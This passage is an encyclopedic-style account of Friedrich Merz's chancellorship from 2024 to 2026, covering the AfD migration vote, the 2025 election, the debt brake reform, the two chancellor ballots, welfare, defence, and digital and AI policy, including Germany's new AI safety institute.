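The CDU conference that rejected Merz in 2018 also ruled out coalitions "and similar forms of cooperation" with both the AfD and the Left, a socialist party. Germans call the barrier against the AfD the "firewall". Merz promised to uphold it when he ran for leader in 2021. He went further on 13 November 2024, a week after Scholz's coalition collapsed and left the Bundestag without a stable majority. He proposed that the Union, SPD and Greens put to a vote only what they had agreed on in advance, so that not even an accidental majority with the AfD could arise.

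On 22 January 2025 a rejected asylum seeker from Afghanistan stabbed a two-year-old boy and a man to death in Aschaffenburg. Merz announced that he would bring proposals on migration to the Bundestag regardless of who voted for them. The main motion, which was not binding on the government, called for permanent border controls, turning back everyone without valid entry papers, including asylum seekers, and detaining people under orders to leave. On 29 January it passed by an announced 348 votes to 345, with ten abstentions. Some 75 of the votes in favour came from the AfD, and it was the first time that a majority in the Bundestag had depended on the party.

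Merz argued that a correct decision does not become wrong because the wrong people agree with it. He had not negotiated with the AfD, the motion contained criticism of the party, and he had asked the SPD and Greens for their support. He said that if the Union dropped every proposal the AfD might back, the AfD would in effect decide what the Union could propose.

Merkel publicly called Merz's decision wrong and reminded him of his offer in November. Scholz said Merz could no longer be trusted to keep the AfD out of power. Others objected to the motion's content, because EU law requires a state to examine which country is responsible for an asylum claim before turning the applicant away. Large demonstrations followed. Two days after the motion passed, a Union bill to limit migration failed by 338 votes to about 350, despite AfD support. Twelve members of the Union's group did not vote.

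Merz's defence rebuts the charge that he cooperated with the AfD in the sense of the 2018 resolution, since they had no agreement, but not the charge that he broke his word. His November proposal, made only eleven weeks earlier, concerned exactly this kind of majority, one that arises without an agreement.

### The election of February 2025

The election on 23 February gave the Union first place, but with its second-worst result since 1949.

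| Party | Share of vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 28.5% | 208 |
| AfD | 20.8% | 152 |
| SPD | 16.4% | 120 |
| Greens | 11.6% | 85 |
| The Left | 8.8% | 64 |
| SSW (Danish and Frisian minority party) | 0.2% | 1 |

The AfD had doubled its share since 2021, the opposite of what Merz had promised when he first ran for leader. The Left had been close to the 5 per cent threshold for entering parliament in January and gained rapidly after the migration vote, campaigning as the firewall's most determined defender. A newer left-wing party, the BSW, missed the threshold by fewer than 10,000 votes. The Union and SPD would have lacked a majority if the BSW had entered parliament, but together they held 328 of 630 seats. Since Merz had excluded the AfD, the SPD was the only party with which the Union could form a two-party majority coalition.

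### Reversing course on the debt brake

The debt brake limits the federal government's structural deficit, the part that does not result from a weak economy, to 0.35 per cent of GDP. On 4 March, before coalition talks had formally begun, Merz and the leaders of the CSU and SPD announced that they would amend it. Under the new rule, only the first 1 per cent of GDP spent on defence and certain other security tasks counts towards the limit. If such spending reached 3.5 per cent of GDP, the government could borrow the remaining 2.5 per cent, more than €100 billion a year, outside the limit. A separate fund of €500 billion, also exempt, would pay for infrastructure and climate protection over twelve years. The changes also let the states run small deficits.

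Amending the constitution requires two-thirds of the Bundestag's members and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat. In the new Bundestag, that meant 420 members. The Union, SPD and Greens had only 413, and the AfD and the Left together had enough seats to block any amendment. But the old Bundestag kept its full powers until the new one met on 25 March, and in it the same three parties held 520 of 733 seats, more than the 489 required.

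Merz therefore needed the Greens, whom he had attacked throughout the campaign. They won €100 billion of the fund for climate spending, a requirement that the money finance additional investment, and a wider definition of security that included aid to Ukraine. The AfD and the Left asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the vote, but it refused. On 18 March more than 510 members voted for the amendment, and the Bundesrat approved it three days later with 53 of its 69 votes.

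The manifesto had promised to keep the debt brake and warned that debts today mean higher taxes tomorrow. In November 2024 Merz had said that reform was possible if it served investment and not consumption or welfare, but two days after the election he still ruled it out in the near future. He justified his later reversal by citing the threat from Russia and doubts about American protection, which had grown when Donald Trump berated Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy in the White House on 28 February.

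This reasonably explains the exemption for defence, since Merz had accepted borrowing for the armed forces in 2022 and the scene in Washington took place after the election. It explains the infrastructure fund much less well. Germany's worn-out railways and bridges were well known before March, and the SPD had campaigned for more borrowing to repair them. Merz accepted the fund largely to secure the SPD's agreement, and a party that needed the SPD or the Greens to govern could have foreseen having to make such a concession. In a poll for the broadcaster ZDF that month, nearly three-quarters of respondents said the charge that Merz had deceived voters was justified.

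### Two ballots for Chancellor

The Union and SPD presented their coalition agreement on 9 April and signed it on 5 May. The Bundestag voted on the new Chancellor the next day. Article 63 of the constitution provides for up to three phases:

1. The Federal President proposes a candidate, and the Bundestag votes without debate. The candidate needs a majority of all members, so absences and abstentions count in effect as votes against.
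2. If the candidate fails, the Bundestag has 14 days to elect someone, still with a majority of all members. It can hold several ballots, and the candidates now come from the Bundestag itself.
3. If nobody succeeds in that time, it votes again at once and the person with the most votes wins. If that is still less than a majority of all members, the President must decide within seven days whether to appoint the winner or call an election.

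The Bundestag elects the Chancellor by secret ballot. Its *Stenografischer Bericht* (2025), the verbatim record of the sitting, gives the first ballot's result as 310 votes for Merz, 307 against, three abstentions and one invalid ballot. He needed 316 votes to win. PBS NewsHour's *Friedrich Merz wins on second ballot to become Germany's chancellor* (2025) reports that no post-war candidate for Chancellor had previously failed on the first ballot.

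The coalition had 328 seats, so at least 18 of its members did not vote for Merz, and more if anyone in the opposition did. One of the 18 may have been absent, because the list of voters includes Roland Theis of the CDU only for the second ballot. At least 17 therefore took part without voting for him.

Rebellions of this size are common. Merkel fell 51 votes short of her coalition's seat total in 2005 and 35 short in 2018, but her majorities were large enough for her to win anyway. Merz could lose only twelve votes and still win. OSW's *Friedrich Merz elected Germany’s Chancellor in the second round of voting* (2025), an analysis by a Polish research institute, reports that observers blamed discontent with the coalition deal and the choice of ministers. In the chamber, the AfD blamed broken election promises, the Left a bad coalition agreement, and the Greens a lack of trust in Merz and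 the SPD leader Lars Klingbeil. Nobody can verify these explanations or tell which of the coalition parties the dissenters came from.

The Bundestag's rules normally required a three-day wait before the next ballot. Waiving it took two-thirds of the members present, and with full attendance the coalition and the Greens would have fallen seven votes short. The Union's leaders therefore spoke to the Left, which was covered by the same 2018 ban on cooperation as the AfD, and the Left co-signed a joint motion. The AfD also voted for the motion. The Greens and the Left both stressed that they were helping to hold a vote and would not vote for Merz.

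That afternoon he received 325 votes, with 289 against, one abstention and three invalid ballots. The Bundestag's *Amtliches Protokoll* (2025), the official minutes, records his election under the second phase of Article 63. He had regained most of the missing votes within hours, which suggests that the dissenters wanted to warn him more than they wanted another Chancellor.

Merz took the oath at 69. He had led a parliamentary group twice and a party for three years, but had never been a minister. Every Chancellor from Ludwig Erhard, who took office in 1963, to Scholz had previously run a federal ministry or a state government.

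## Governing since May 2025, including policy on AI

Merz governs with a narrow majority, and at the start SPD ministers ran several of the departments his promises depended on. Lars Klingbeil took finance, Boris Pistorius defence and Bärbel Bas labour, while the Union held the foreign, interior and economics ministries.

The coalition's first serious failure came in July 2025. The Union's leaders had agreed to support Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor nominated by the SPD, for the Federal Constitutional Court. As in the ballot for Chancellor, they had made the deal without knowing whether their members would vote for it. So many members objected to her views on abortion that the leaders called off the vote at the last moment. She withdrew in August, and the Bundestag elected a different SPD nominee in September.

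Merz had more success with company taxes, the subject he knew best. A law of July 2025 lets firms write off up to 30 per cent of the value of new machinery each year until the end of 2027. It also cuts corporation tax from 15 to 10 per cent, by one percentage point a year from 2028. The total burden, including local business tax, will not come close to the 25 per cent cap in the Union's manifesto until 2032. The Bundesrat agreed after the federal government promised to compensate local authorities and states for much of the lost revenue. Schröder had won over the states in a similar way in 2000, when Merz was on the losing side.

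The day after the government took office, the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt of the CSU, ordered the police to turn asylum seekers back at the borders. In June 2025 a Berlin court held that the police had unlawfully turned back three Somalis, but the government continued the practice. First-time asylum applications fell from about 230,000 in 2024 to about 113,000 in 2025. They had already dropped by almost a third in the year before Merz took office, so his border policy explains at most part of the decline.

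### Defence and infrastructure

In his first statement to the Bundestag as Chancellor, Merz promised to make the Bundeswehr the strongest conventional army in Europe. The change to the debt brake in March 2025 had removed the main financial obstacle. The 2026 budget provided about €108 billion for defence, including €25.5 billion from the special fund of 2022. The government planned to reach NATO's new target for core defence spending, 3.5 per cent of GDP, in 2029, six years before the alliance's deadline.

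By June 2026 the government had signed military procurement contracts worth about €85 billion, a record, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Prosperity for young people* (2026), a summary of Merz's speech to German industry. Signed contracts show more progress than a budget plan, but the army still has to wait for the equipment.

In December 2025 the Bundestag passed a military service law intended to increase the number of active soldiers from about 184,000 to 260,000 by 2035. The law requires young men to fill in a questionnaire and to attend a medical examination, with the examination requirement being phased in. Service remains voluntary unless the Bundestag passes another law. Many in the Union had wanted a firmer commitment to conscription, but the SPD resisted this.

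The €500 billion infrastructure fund, of which the states receive €100 billion, has been harder to defend. The Greens insisted that the money pay for additional investment, so the law requires the federal government to spend at least 10 per cent of its ordinary budget on investment before it draws on the fund. If that investment exceeds 10 per cent, the government can still move existing projects into the fund and spend the freed money on something else. In November 2025 the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, estimated that less than half of the planned spending from the fund would be additional.

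The economy grew by only about 0.2 per cent in 2025, after two years of contraction. Public works take years to plan and build, so it is too early to judge the fund by this figure. Merz prefers to cite new businesses. Merz (2026), in *Regierungserklärung von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz zum Europäischen Rat am 18./19. Juni 2026*, told the Bundestag that founders had launched more than 3,500 start-ups in 2025, 30 per cent more than the year before.

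### Welfare and pensions

In August 2025 Merz said that Germany could no longer afford its welfare state in its present form. Bas, also co-leader of the SPD, called this "bullshit". The two nevertheless agreed that autumn to replace the *Bürgergeld*, as the Union's manifesto had promised. Under the new rules, claimants who repeatedly miss appointments at the job centre can lose their entire standard benefit.

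In arguing for stricter rules on the benefit, Merz had spoken of saving around €5 billion a year. His government brought in the stricter rules, but its bill estimated direct savings of less than €100 million in each of the first two years. Few claimants refuse all cooperation, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2019 that the state must secure a minimum standard of living, which limits how far and how often it may cut payments. Larger savings would require many more claimants to find jobs.

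A dispute over pensions divided the Union. Under the coalition agreement, the standard pension was to stay at 48 per cent of average earnings until 2031. The bill also used that level as the starting point for later years, which would cost about €120 billion more by 2040. Eighteen young members of the Union's parliamentary group objected that their generation would have to pay for this, and the coalition could lose only twelve votes. Merz backed the SPD's bill and promised that a commission would prepare a more fundamental reform. The Left announced that it would abstain, which made defeat unlikely. On 5 December 2025 the bill passed with 318 votes, two more than an absolute majority, so the abstention was not needed.

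The commission reported in 2026. Its main proposal was an additional statutory pension that invests each person's contributions, whereas the existing system uses current workers' contributions to pay current pensioners. The commission also suggested reducing the incentives to retire early. In June Merz called for legislation based on its recommendations. Funded pensions mainly help people with decades of work ahead, because the capital needs time to grow. Meanwhile, workers must keep paying for today's pensioners. The plan addresses the young members' complaint about the long term but does little about the cost of the 2025 law.

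### Ukraine and the United States

Four days after taking office, Merz travelled to Kyiv with the leaders of France, Britain and Poland. Germany set aside about €11.5 billion for military aid to Ukraine in 2026, more than in any earlier year. In opposition, Merz had pressed Scholz to supply Taurus cruise missiles, which can hit targets about 500 kilometres away, but as chancellor he announced no delivery in 2025, and his government stopped publishing details of its arms shipments.

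Merz's most ambitious proposal, made in September 2025, was to lend Ukraine about €140 billion, backed by Russian central bank assets frozen in the EU. Belgium, where most of the assets are held, feared it would have to bear the losses if Russia won a legal claim. The plan failed, and in December the EU's leaders agreed instead to borrow €90 billion together to fund Ukraine for two years. German conservatives usually oppose such joint European debt.

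Merz, a former chairman of Atlantik-Brücke, came to office with long-standing ties to the United States. He visited Donald Trump in June 2025 without a public quarrel. In July he welcomed the EU's trade deal with Washington, which put a 15 per cent tariff on most European exports, but then warned that it would considerably damage the German economy.

Merz's language about the United States has become much cooler. According to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says Europe still far too dependent on software from US* (2025), he told a business audience that rules were no longer being observed there and that the changes would not be reversed. In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Merz bei der Münchner Sicherheitskonferenz* (2026), he recalled that he used to attend the conference mainly to cultivate relations with American friends, and disclosed that he was talking to President Emmanuel Macron about European nuclear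 deterrence. Germany still depends on American nuclear weapons and intelligence, so this is not a break with Washington, but Merz has concluded that Europe must be able to do more if American support weakens.

In June 2026, Germany failed for the first time to win a seat on the United Nations Security Council. Merz wanted to try again, according to a headline in Express' *Merz will KI kontrollieren* (2026).

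### A ministry for digital affairs

Before Merz took office, several federal ministries shared responsibility for digital policy. He created a Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation and chose Karsten Wildberger, a physicist who had run the company behind the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn, to lead it. The ministry took over data policy, telecommunications networks and the modernisation of public administration. Earlier coordinators could only ask other ministries to use compatible systems, but most larger federal IT spending needs the new ministry's approval, with exceptions for areas such as defence.

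The digital ministry's main technical project is the "Deutschland-Stack", a shared set of standards, cloud infrastructure and a platform for running public authorities' applications. A digital identity wallet and a government app are to use it. After a year in office, the ministry reported 1.5 million downloads of the digital vehicle registration document in six months (Bundesregierung's *Zur Zwischenbilanz des BMDS nach einem Jahr*, 2026). The downloads show that people want this service, but it covers only a small part of what they need from the state.

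Computing capacity is the ministry's other large task. Companies need data centres, at home or abroad, to train AI models and run them for many users. According to the Federal Chancellery, Merz said in June 2026 that Germany would expand its capacity "massively" under a data centre strategy the government had adopted. Germany is also bidding for one of the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Private companies have supplied much of the new capacity so far. In 2025, for example, Deutsche Telekom and the American chipmaker Nvidia announced a €1 billion AI data centre in Munich.

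Digital sovereignty, the ability to use and control digital technology without depending on foreign suppliers, has several layers. A data centre in Munich keeps data under German law, but its chips still come from an American company. At a Franco-German summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, described in the Federal Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*, Merz and Macron both called for more independence but disagreed on how to achieve it. Macron wanted Europeans to choose European products wherever they exist, according to heise's *Sovereignty Summit*. Merz put more emphasis on building Europe's own capabilities, and promised the federal administration "sovereign digital workplaces" within three years. Macron's approach gives European suppliers customers at once, even if their products are worse or more expensive. Merz's approach leaves buyers more choice, but European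 suppliers may never catch up without enough customers to grow.

### The EU AI Act and industry

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI and requires the makers of systems it classes as high-risk to assess and reduce risks, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in products such as machines. German manufacturers complain that other EU laws already require them to prove these products are safe, so they would have to do similar work twice.

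Merz took up this complaint in April 2026 at the Hannover Messe, the annual industrial fair. Reuters' *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026) reports that he promised to push for less AI regulation in general and, where possible, to free industrial AI from what he called a "regulatory straightjacket". He argued that AI in factories needs more freedom than consumer AI because it raises productivity and cuts costs.

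The distinction has some merit. A system that sorts job applicants may endanger their rights, while one that finds faulty screws poses little danger to anyone's. But the Act already distinguishes by use, and most factory software that does work like checking screws is not high-risk under it. An exemption matters most for AI whose failure could injure someone, such as a system that stops a robot when a worker comes near. The case for exempting these systems depends on whether the other safety laws cover the same failures.

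In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal that gave Merz part of what he wanted. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products. It also removed machinery from the direct scope of those rules and left the Commission to set AI safety requirements under the EU's machinery law. The exemption benefits machine builders, one of Germany's largest industries, but does not cover industrial AI as a whole.

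### The Digital Summit of November 2026

Merz gave his fullest account of AI at the government's Digital Summit in Berlin on 2 November 2026. Euronews' *Merz beim Digitalgipfel* (2026) reports that he defined AI as "automated problem-solving competence" and expected it to solve problems in every field of research and every part of society. He also announced more AI infrastructure and computing capacity (*Digitalgipfel*, 2026).

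Merz demanded in a speech that AI follow human values, which Kerl (2026), in *Merz*, an article on the CDU's website, presents as the speech's main message. He said that people and their dignity had to remain at the centre of politics (dpa's *Shake Hands mit Maschine*, 2026). He saw no reason for haste at any price and said that politics should keep to the pace of human life (Rhein-Zeitung's *Merz*, 2026).

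In the same speech Merz called for speed and said that Germany must become a front-runner. The government's AI taskforce, which the digital ministry leads, was more urgent still. Its final report, presented at the summit, gave Germany 12 to 18 months to make the decisive choices before the gap to the United States and China became too wide. dpa lists its targets for 2030:

- at least 80 per cent of large companies and 55 per cent of small and medium-sized ones use AI
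- the number of AI start-ups triples
- AI accounts for more than 10 per cent of economic output
- 90 per cent of federal authorities use at least one AI application for their core tasks

The government relies on the best American AI models for now so that German companies remain competitive, while supporting the development of German and European models to rival them later. The taskforce also wants closer cooperation with France and Canada on alternatives to the large models.

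Critics doubted that the second part of this strategy would ever catch up with the first. In *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), two staff members of the Centre for Digital Rights and Democracy welcomed Merz's statement that AI is a matter of social policy. They objected that the summit included hardly any critics from civil society and that the government was working for deregulation in the EU. They wrote that German governments had followed the same double strategy for decades while dependence on American companies kept growing.

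In *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Leisegang (2026) also objected, on data protection grounds, that the government wants to loosen EU rules so that companies can train AI models on personal data. Leisegang argued that the change would benefit the largest American and Chinese companies most, undermining the independence Merz wants, and would weaken citizens' rights. The government does not appear to have replied publicly to either criticism.

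The point about dependence is better supported than the other. Using American models in the meantime is reasonable, because a German company that waits for a European equivalent may lose its customers first. But each company that builds its software around an American model makes a later switch more expensive. The taskforce's targets don't discourage this, because a firm that uses only American AI counts towards the 80 per cent the same as one that uses a European model. Germany could therefore meet the target and be more dependent than before.

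Leisegang's claim about who gains from looser data rules is less certain. Large companies have more computing power to exploit the extra data, but they also have other data sources and more lawyers to deal with strict rules, so European start-ups might benefit more relative to their size. His objection that citizens would lose protection holds either way.

### Safety and loss of control

Merz does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI as a catastrophic risk or about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Press reports of the summit speech mention neither. The dangers he raised there were that power and resources would shift to those who control the technology, and that Germany might be unable to shape the technical basis of its own freedom.

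His government has nevertheless begun to build an institution that could study such risks. On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, a cabinet committee that Merz chairs, decided to set up a German AI Safety and Security Institute. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) note in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the decision came more than two years after Germany had endorsed an international statement supporting such institutes. The institute began as a "virtual" body in Berlin, drawing on staff at the Federal Office for Information Security, which handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency, which oversees the AI Act in Germany.

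The institute is to test advanced models and advise the government, with no power to regulate. The roles are separated because AI companies may refuse to show the institute an unreleased model if a regulator could use what it learns against them. Pralle and colleagues note that the present arrangement fits poorly with that aim, because both host authorities have enforcement powers.

The government's first decision seems to have mainly covered cybersecurity. Outside proposals would add biological and chemical weapons and loss of control over AI. The digital ministry has promised a broader remit in a second phase but has not defined its limits. The institute's legal form was also undecided in August. Proposals for its budget ranged from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, similar to the £66 million Britain spends on its own institute. Ordinary public-sector pay may be too low to attract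 specialists whom AI companies also want, so Pralle and colleagues suggest setting up the institute as a state-owned company, which could pay more.

### Political trouble in 2026

The CDU re-elected Merz as leader in February 2026 with about 91 per cent of the vote, but his government was already unpopular. In August 2025 the polling institute Forsa had put the AfD ahead of the Union by 26 per cent to 24, and found that 67 per cent of respondents were dissatisfied with Merz's work. In June 2026 Merkel gave him unexpected support by publicly rejecting the charge that his government had achieved nothing.

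Merz reshuffled his team in July. Franziska Hoppermann, a member of the Bundestag from Hamburg, became general secretary of the CDU, responsible for the party's organisation and campaigns. She replaced Carsten Linnemann, an ally of Merz from the party's business wing, who had held the post since 2023.

Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Berlin elected new state parliaments in September. The CDU had led the government of Saxony-Anhalt since 2002 and that of Berlin since 2023. Its defeats that month led to calls for Merz to resign, but he stayed in office.

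The constitution makes it hard to force a Chancellor out. The Bundestag can remove one only by electing a successor with a majority of all members, or 316 votes. The parties other than the Union and the AfD have 270 seats, so nobody can replace Merz without votes from his own group or from the AfD. If he resigned, the Bundestag would have to elect a successor by the procedure that took two ballots in May 2025. Any CDU candidate would again need SPD votes, so Merz's opponents within the Union would have to agree on someone the SPD accepts. That person would inherit the same coalition and narrow majority.
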